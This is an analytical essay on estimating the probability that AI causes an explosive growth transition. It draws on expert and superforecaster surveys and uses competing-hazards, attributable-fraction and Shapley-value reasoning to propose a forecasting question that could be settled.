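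Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

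Economists' median forecast was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Respondents also forecast its growth under a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and just as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario | Typical 80% range |
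|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

A typical economist gives about a 10% chance of growth above 7% if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives 1.4%. This is a rough minimum, since AI could still reach the rapid scenario's abilities after 2030.

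The survey is less informative about explosive growth. When Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into one distribution for each group, they capped growth at 10%, although some AI experts had predicted much more. So in the combined distributions, a forecast of 11% counts the same as one of 50%.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the probability that technology would improve dramatically faster as a result, for example ten times faster. In the 2022 survey, the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The question treats AI as the cause, but it is about technological progress rather than economic output. In a later survey in the same series, of 2,778 researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was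 2047.

Metaculus has asked whether world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This question concerns how abruptly growth will speed up, and a forecaster could answer it confidently without any view on the cause. Metaculus has also asked whether world output will grow by at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. That question is closer to the conditional estimates above, but another technology could cause the growth.

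### What each number is a probability of

| Source | Probability | Of what | Given what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of past doublings | 29% | A transition within about a century, from any cause | Nothing |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 14% | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Nothing |
| Cotra, cited by Davidson | 80% | AI drives world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100 | Nothing |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About 50% | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by 2100 | Nothing |
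| Erdil and Besiroglu | 33–66% | Explosive growth by 2100 | AGI by 2100 |
| Davidson, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% | Explosive growth by 2100 | Sufficiently advanced AI |
| Barnett, in the Epoch AI podcast | 70–80% | Growth above 30% a year | Cheap AI as good as people at everything |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | About 10% | American growth above 7% a year in 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
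| AI Impacts, 2022 | 80% | Technology improves about ten times faster because of AI, within 30 years | AI better and cheaper than people at every task |
| Erdil's 2022 essay | 65% | AI is the cause | A transition happens |

Only Erdil's 65% is an estimate of what would cause a growth transition, given that one occurs. The estimates that assume advanced AI can't be used to calculate this probability, because they leave out how likely a transition would be without advanced AI. Roodman's 2047 is a date, so it does not belong in the table of probabilities.

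Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the proportion of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. Asking experts how much of a change in economic growth they would attribute to AI would bring surveys much closer to measuring cause.

### Disagreement about arrival and effect

Economists and people who expect explosive growth disagree mainly about how much AI would raise growth once it arrived, which matters more to the forecast than when it arrives. The economists' median forecasts are 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which they give a 14% chance. Together these imply average growth of about 2.3% otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would lift the overall forecast only to 2.9%, while keeping it at 14% but expecting 30% growth in that scenario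 would lift the forecast to 6.2%.

Karger and colleagues found that their respondents' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views about the economic effects of highly capable AI. They also found more disagreement within each group of respondents than between groups. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people mostly disagree about how quickly AI will improve. That may be true in some circles. Erdil and Barnett, for example, both expect AI to transform the economy, but their estimates of how long it will take growth to exceed 5% differ by a factor of two or three.

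Some of the disagreement about effects arises because the questions set different conditions. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Erdil and Besiroglu gave their even odds on the assumption that AI had actually automated nearly everything. An economist who expected firms to take thirty years to adopt AI could accept both their estimate and a forecast of 3.5% growth in the 2040s.

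*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, reports that economists' reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, construction delays, ageing populations and the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some economists also expected that if AI advanced rapidly, wars, social collapse or people leaving work would reduce output. Their low growth forecasts therefore do not always mean that they expect AI to have little effect.

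Erdil replies that companies already know how to take on new workers, who usually become productive within about six months. If AI could do a whole job, companies would not need to reorganise around it as they did around electricity. This argument works well for AI that can replace a worker, but poorly for AI that does most of a job and leaves the rest to people. Economists who expect slow adoption may simply think it will be much longer before AI can do whole jobs.

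Growth also depends on the cost of running AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing needed to replace a worker would cost about $15,000 if software becomes as efficient as the brain. In their simplest model, people would then have to save about 20% of output for growth to reach 30% a year. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which they think is possible, people would have to save everything they produce. They expect falling chip prices to solve this problem. At the rate they cite, prices would take a little over eight years to fall tenfold. Their estimate leaves out the cost of robots.

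### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody has a track record of forecasting growth transitions. Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical questions, many of which had answers within a year or so. There is little evidence that this skill extends to economic growth in the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute says it will take time to learn whose predictions in the survey were most accurate.

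Several groups of forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it by then. Erdil said on the Epoch AI podcast that he had also been too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion in yearly revenue, but by 2025 he expected them to get there in 2028 or 2029. He considered revenue more relevant to growth than test scores, and cut his estimate of the time until AI could do all remote work from 40 years to 30.

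These errors are a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than those forecasters did. They are much weaker evidence of how strongly it would affect growth, because AI can win medals and earn revenue without speeding up the whole economy. The survey's first growth forecasts cover 2025–29, when even Erdil expected fairly ordinary growth, so 2.5% growth in those years would match the economists' forecasts without contradicting his.

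## How to calculate the probability that AI is the cause

The probability that AI causes a growth transition is the probability that a transition happens multiplied by the probability that AI is the cause if one does. Erdil's count of past doublings gives a 29% chance of a transition within five doublings of world output, or about a century at the present pace, and he gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause. So

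0.29 × 0.65 = 0.19

That leaves a 10% chance that something else causes a transition in that time and a 71% chance that none happens. These inputs are illustrative. The 65% dates from 2022, and a forecaster today could reasonably choose other numbers.

The multiplication is right, but it doesn't show how new evidence should change the probability. To see that, we can treat the transition as the result of whichever comes first, AI or some other cause.

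### Two competing hazards

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it has not happened yet. Medical statisticians use hazards to study competing risks, such as death from cancer and death from heart disease, where whichever happens first rules out the other.

Here the unit of time is one doubling of output. If the total hazard of a transition is a constant h, the chance of five doublings without one is e^(−5h). For this to equal 71%, h must be about 0.069. AI's 65% of that is 0.045 per doubling, which leaves 0.024 for everything else. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, give the formula for the chance that a particular cause comes first when hazards are constant. In this case,

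chance that AI causes a transition within x doublings = a/(a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)x))

where a is AI's hazard and r is the hazard of the rest. The second factor is the chance of any transition, and the first is the chance that AI is the cause. With a = 0.045, r = 0.024 and x = 5, the result is again 19%.

A constant hazard is an approximation, because Erdil's calculation averages over many possible rates and each doubling without a transition is evidence for a lower rate. The hazard starts at 0.076 per doubling and falls to 0.064 after five doublings without a transition. This decline makes little difference over a century, but over fifty doublings his formula gives an 88% chance of a transition, compared with 97% for a constant hazard.

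### Why the 65% cannot stay fixed

Suppose AI systems start running ordinary companies with almost no staff, and a forecaster decides that this triples AI's hazard to 0.135. Nothing has changed for the other causes, so their hazard stays at 0.024.

| Within five doublings | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any transition | 29% | 55% |
| Transition caused by AI | 19% | 47% |
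| Transition caused by something else | 10% | 8% |
| AI's share as first cause | 65% | 85% |

A forecaster who raised the chance of a transition to 55% but kept AI's share at 65% would get a 36% chance that AI causes the transition and a 19% chance that something else does. That can't be right, because evidence about AI alone shouldn't nearly double the chance of another cause. The opposite mistake is to raise AI's share to 85% but leave the chance of a transition at 29%, which gives AI only a 25% chance.

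The odds give AI's new share. Before the evidence, the odds that AI would be the cause were 65 to 35. Tripling AI's hazard makes them 195 to 35, so its share is 85%. Discouraging evidence works the same way. If AI's hazard fell to a third of its original value, the chance of a transition would fall to 18%, AI's share to 38%, and the chance of an AI-caused transition to 7%.

The chance that something else comes first falls from 10% to 8%, even though its hazard has not changed, because AI now comes before it more often. Koller and colleagues describe the reverse effect in an imaginary trial of a drug that halves the hazard of death from one disease and does nothing about other causes of death. More patients die of those other causes because more of them live long enough to do so.

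### Coming first and making the difference

AI's 85% share is the chance that AI comes first, given that a transition happens. It is the same for any period, since a/(a + r) does not depend on x. But a forecaster may want to know how much of the chance of a transition by a certain date would disappear without AI. This is the attributable share:

attributable share = 1 − P(transition without AI) / P(transition)

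If AI's hazard is 0.135 per doubling and the hazard from other causes is 0.024, the chance of a transition within five doublings is 55%. Without AI, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.024 × 5), or 11%. The attributable share is therefore 79%. This share falls over longer periods, because another cause would probably have arrived by then.

| Doublings | Chance of a transition | Chance without AI | AI's share as first cause | Attributable share |
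|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 55% | 11% | 85% | 79% |
| 10 | 80% | 21% | 85% | 73% |
| 20 | 96% | 38% | 85% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99% | 70% | 85% | 30% |

A doubling here means a fixed period of about twenty years, the time output takes to double at the present pace. The period is fixed because an AI-driven transition would make output double much faster. Fifty doublings would take about a thousand years, so the last row shows the direction and isn't a forecast.

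The gap between the last two columns is easier to see with 10,000 imaginary worlds. Within five doublings, 5,484 of them have a transition, and AI comes first in 4,656 (85%) of those. In 303 of the worlds where AI comes first, another cause would have produced a transition before the deadline. The other 4,353, or 79% of the 5,484, would not have had a transition in time without AI.

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) explains how epidemiologists make this distinction. An etiologic case is a patient who would not have fallen ill when they did without the exposure. An excess case is a patient who would not have fallen ill by the end of the study without it. All 4,656 worlds are etiologic cases for AI, but the 303 are not excess cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that brings on asthma in people who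 would eventually have developed it anyway. The usual formulas for attributable fractions miss these people, so they tend to underestimate how many cases the allergen caused.

The broader count matches the legal standard. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005), courts treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. A historian of the transition would probably also use the broader count, which gives 85%. The attributable share is the number needed by someone who wants to know whether the world would still reach fast growth by 2126 if AI research stalled.

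For most diseases, the choice of period makes little difference. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the excess fraction as a function of age but finds that it usually varies little. The excess fraction for a growth transition varies much more because the chance of a transition approaches 100% as the period lengthens, which leaves few transitions that only AI could have brought about in time.

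### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what has to be true before anyone can read an attributable share as a probability of causation. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both in fact happened. Let the cause be continued progress in AI and the outcome be a transition by a certain date. Under two assumptions,

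probability of necessity = 1 − 1/RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the chance of the outcome with the cause divided by the chance without it. In the example, RR is 55/11, or about 4.8 before rounding, and the result is the same 79%.

One assumption is that AI never prevents a transition that would otherwise have happened. AI could do so by causing a catastrophe, or by frightening governments into banning brain emulation along with AI. If the assumption fails, 79% becomes a lower bound on the probability of necessity. If AI prevented the transition in every world where another cause would have worked, all the transitions that did occur would have needed AI, and the probability would be 100%.

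The other assumption is that nothing makes both AI and fast growth more likely. Cheap computing plainly might. Suppose that half of all possible worlds have cheap computing, and AI arrives in 80% of those worlds and 20% of the rest. Without AI, the chance of a transition is 30% where computing is cheap and 10% where it is not, and AI adds 30 percentage points in either case. Comparing worlds with AI to worlds without it gives

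1 − 14%/56% = 75%

But most worlds without AI also lack cheap computing. The proper comparison is with the worlds that have AI, if AI were removed and their chips left in place. The chance of a transition would then be 26% rather than 14%, and the probability of necessity is 54%. Tian and Pearl's correction term for this kind of bias gives the same answer.

Courts have often accepted that an exposure probably caused an illness if it more than doubles the risk, because the formula 1 − 1/(relative risk) gives 50% when the risk doubles. Tian and Pearl consider this test cautious as long as nothing else explains the association. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, adds that an exposure that fails the test may still be the probable cause, since the formula gives only a lower bound. AI would pass this test easily at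 five doublings and fail it after about 28, even though its chance of having come first would be 85% throughout.

Climate scientists use the same formula for extreme weather. They estimate the chance of a heatwave in the actual climate, p₁, and in a climate without human influence, p₀, and calculate 1 − p₀/p₁. *DADA* (2015) quotes a typical result, that it is very likely that over half the risk of European summers more than 1.6°C above normal is attributable to human influence. This would be a good template for statements about AI and growth, because it includes a threshold and allows for uncertainty about the share. However, climate scientists can run well-tested physical models with and without the extra greenhouse gases, while nobody has a comparably tested model of the world economy without AI.

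### When the hazards are linked

The 79% figure is also based on the assumption that the two hazards are independent. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (2013) calls this assumption unrealistic in practice. It is unrealistic for AI too, because emulation and AI both need enormous amounts of computing, so a long slump in chip making would delay both.

Even perfect data would not reveal how closely the causes are linked. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (Akhmedov 2026) explains that data on competing risks include only the first event and its cause, and that different relationships between the causes can produce exactly the same data. A full history of the 10,000 worlds would list the 4,656 where AI came first, but not when another cause would have arrived in them. If another cause was always a year behind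 because it needed the same chips, nearly all the transitions would have happened by the deadline anyway, and the attributable share would be close to zero. If nothing else was close in any of those worlds, the share would be 85%. The bounds are therefore 0–85%, and *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) describes such bounds as wide and uninformative.

A forecaster therefore has to judge how the causes are linked. Gatto and Campbell's arithmetic suggests that the more requirements AI shares with its rivals, the more often one of them could have taken its place. Suppose AI needs cheap power to cause a transition, while a rival technology needs two other things, and each of the three has a 40% chance of being available. If AI arrives, both technologies will have everything they need 6.4% of the time. If the rival instead needs the same cheap power and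 only one other thing, that rises to 16%.

The answer also depends on how we imagine removing AI. Koller and colleagues give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy prevented those deaths, deaths from heart disease would not change much, but if everyone gave up smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Similarly, governments might stop AI by banning large data centres, which would also hold back emulation. If the ban halved the other hazard, the chance of a transition without AI would be 6% and AI's attributable share would be 89%. But if AI research simply failed and investors moved their money and chips into emulation, that hazard might double, in which case the chance without AI would be 21% and the attributable share 61%. A forecast of the attributable share should therefore specify what stops AI.

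### Dividing credit among joint causes

A competing-hazards model assigns each transition a single cause. This works for comparing AI with emulation, but not for a transition that needs both AI and cheap robots. The invented numbers below give the chance of a transition by some date.

| Available technology | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|
| Neither AI nor cheap robots | 5% |
| Cheap robots only | 8% |
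| AI only | 15% |
| Both | 55% |

AI's attributable share is 1 − 8/55, or 85%, and the robots' share is 1 − 15/55, or 73%. Both shares are correct, and they add up to 158% because most of these transitions need both technologies.

Health researchers often face this problem. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease* combines the fractions for three measures of poor child growth by multiplying the parts that each leaves unexplained and subtracting the product from 1. Here, the same method gives AI and robots a combined share of 1 − 0.15 × 0.27, or 96%. The method keeps the total below 100%, but the correct figure in this example is 1 − 5/55, or 91%. It also doesn't show how much credit each technology should get.

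In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among causes. His method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If AI comes first, it raises the chance of a transition from 5% to 15%, or 10 points. If robots come first, adding AI raises the chance from 8% to 55%, or 47 points. AI's average contribution, called its Shapley value, is therefore 28.5 points, and the robots' is 21.5. Together they account for the full 50-point rise from 5% to 55%, so AI gets 57% of the credit.

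A Shapley value divides a total fairly, but the result depends on how the analyst lists the causes. If a transition needs both AI and robots, each gets half the credit. If the analyst lists the robots' motors and batteries as separate necessary causes, AI's credit drops to a third, although nothing in the world has changed. For that reason, a Shapley value should not replace Erdil's 65%, which is a probability. The 57% is AI's share of the credit, not its chance of being the cause. In this example, AI and the robots would each very probably be a necessary cause.

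The simplest solution in the worked example is to count joint transitions separately. If a fifth of the transitions in the AI column also needed another new technology that people developed without much help from AI, the 47% would split into 37% for AI alone and 9% for joint transitions.

### The reserve for unknown causes

The hazard of 0.024 has to cover emulation, other known technologies that forecasters may have dismissed too quickly, and technologies that nobody has thought of. It can't be found by subtracting what AI explains, because causes can overlap. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake in research on breast cancer, where the major risk factors have an attributable fraction of about 25% and people have taken this to mean that 75% of the disease remains unexplained. In the example with robots, AI's share is 85% and the robots' share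 is 73%, so subtracting the robots' share from 100% would leave only 27% for AI.

It is better to estimate the reserve separately and let it rise over time, since an unforeseen technology is more likely to cause a late transition than an early one. Suppose the other hazard is 0.012 per doubling for the first two doublings and 0.032 for the next three. The total over the five doublings is the same as before, and with AI's hazard at 0.135 per doubling, the chance of an AI-caused transition stays at 47%. But the probability that AI is the cause would be 92% if the transition comes in the next forty years and 81% if it comes in the sixty years after that. A single figure such as 65% or 85% hides this difference, which matters most to someone who cares about the near future.

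Progress in AI could also raise the reserve by speeding up brain mapping and materials research, so a forecaster who triples AI's hazard should perhaps raise the reserve too. Doubling the reserve to 0.048 would raise the chance of a transition to 60% and lower AI's share to 74%. The chance of an AI-caused transition would fall only from 47% to 44%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 29% comes from an outside view, which is a forecast based on how often similar events have happened, and the 65% comes from an inside view, which looks at the technologies involved. Roodman argues for using both, and cites work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which adding an outside view made predictions more accurate. He thinks forecasters need not combine the two with a formula, because the disagreement between them often helps most. A forecaster who uses a formula can easily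 count some evidence twice.

The 29% already reflects that the industrial period has lasted ten doublings without another transition. Lowering it because growth still looks ordinary would count part of that evidence twice. Similarly, Erdil chose 65% partly because AI research was already the only serious contender he could see. The hazard of 0.045 depends on that judgment, so the hazard should change only in response to what people have learned about AI since 2022.

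Expert forecasts can cause a larger error. Suppose a forecaster triples AI's hazard because AI systems have improved faster than expected, and then triples it again because experts now expect advanced AI sooner. If the experts changed their minds because of the same improvements, the second tripling counts the same evidence twice, and would wrongly raise the chance of an AI-caused transition from 47% to 83%.

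Roodman's accelerating curve and Erdil's count of doublings are competing interpretations of much the same record of world output, so a forecaster should take a weighted average of their probabilities. Erdil's count gives a 29% chance of a transition within a century, while Roodman's curve makes one almost certain. With a weight of 80% on Erdil's count and 20% on Roodman's curve, the average is 43%. The curve does not identify a cause. Roodman names AI as the most plausible reason for a great increase in output, but that is an inside view, and a forecaster who has already used it to reach the 65% should not count it again.

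It helps to decide which hazards a piece of evidence affects before changing any number. A test showing that AI can run a factory would affect only AI's hazard. A discovery that energy supplies can grow much faster than expected would affect both hazards, as would a worldwide turn against economic growth. If both hazards double, the chance of a transition rises but AI's share stays the same.

Erdil's count gives a 14% chance of a transition within two doublings. He calculated that raising this to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely if a transition is that close as if it is not. He thought progress in AI by early 2022 was nowhere near strong enough evidence. For the chance within two doublings to reach 50%, AI's hazard would have to be about seven times its original value, if the other hazard stayed the same.

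### What moves the answer most

The table below starts from the case where AI's hazard has tripled, then halves or doubles one hazard at a time. All figures are for five doublings.

| Change | Any transition | AI-caused transition | AI's share as first cause | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 47% | 85% | 79% |
| AI's hazard halved | 37% | 27% | 74% | 69% |
| AI's hazard doubled | 77% | 71% | 92% | 85% |
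| Other hazard halved | 52% | 48% | 92% | 89% |
| Other hazard doubled | 60% | 44% | 74% | 64% |

The probability of an AI-caused transition depends mostly on AI's hazard. Halving or doubling that hazard changes the probability to 27% or 71%, while halving or doubling the hazard from other causes only moves it between 44% and 48%. So for estimating whether AI will transform the economy this century, it is much more useful to study whether AI can replace most workers and how quickly companies would adopt it than to study emulation and molecular manufacturing.

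The attributable share is more sensitive to the other hazard, which moves it between 64% and 89%, than to AI's hazard, which moves it between 69% and 85%. The share is also the number that depends on how the hazards are linked and how we imagine removing AI, so a forecaster should be less confident in it.

Definitions can matter as much as evidence. In the earlier example, deciding that joint transitions don't count would reduce the probability from 47% to 37%, a bigger change than doubling or halving the other hazard would make.

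### A forecasting question that could be settled

Two forecasters who both say "40%" may still disagree if one means that AI comes first and the other means that no transition would happen without it. Defining the terms of the forecasting question in advance can prevent this. The rules below are one way to do so.

| Part of the question | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Growth threshold | World output, after inflation, is at least 61% higher than in any year up to five years earlier |
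| Date | The threshold is met by the end of 2046, with a second question for 2126 |
| Test of cause | A panel estimates the chance that the threshold would not have been met within ten years of the actual date if AI systems had stopped improving at the end of 2026 |
| Mixed cases | AI counts as a cause even if other things were also necessary, and the panel reports separately whether another new technology was |

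A 61% rise over five years is growth of 10% a year. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's test for explosive growth, a recovery from a recession does not count. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so the organisers should wait two or three years before declaring that the economy has met the threshold.

The panel should leave chips, power stations and other technologies as they were at the end of 2026 and assume that AI research stalls for technical reasons. This avoids the ambiguity about bans. An emulated brain would count as another technology, but a technology that AI systems invented with little human help would count as AI, as in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

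The question would resolve at 0% if no transition occurred, and otherwise at the panel's median estimate. If the median were a 70% chance that the transition needed AI, forecasters would be scored as if the answer were 70%. A yes-or-no resolution would discard the panel's uncertainty. Historians still disagree about coal's role in the Industrial Revolution, so they would probably be uncertain about AI's role too.

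Because of the ten-year limit, this question is mainly about which cause came first. With the hazard from other causes at 0.024 per doubling, there is only about a 1% chance that one of them would arrive in the ten years after AI. To estimate the attributable share as well, the organisers could ask the panel how likely the world would have been to meet the threshold by the original deadline without AI.

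For 2046, the original hazards give a 7% chance of a transition and a 4% chance of one that AI causes. With AI's hazard tripled, these become 15% and 12%. In both cases the question would most likely resolve at zero, which would be weak evidence about which forecaster had the better model. Organisers could make the question more informative by asking for new forecasts every year and publishing the two hazards behind each one. Readers could then see whether a forecaster had changed their mind about AI, its rivals, or growth in general.

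Asking panel members to estimate how long the transition would have been delayed without AI, and to name what would have caused it instead, would make them less likely to credit AI simply because it is everywhere. The organisers should also choose the data in advance, including labour's share of income and where growth sped up first. However, if AI caused a catastrophe that ended both growth and forecasting, nobody would be left to score the question, so forecasters would have no incentive to account for that possibility.
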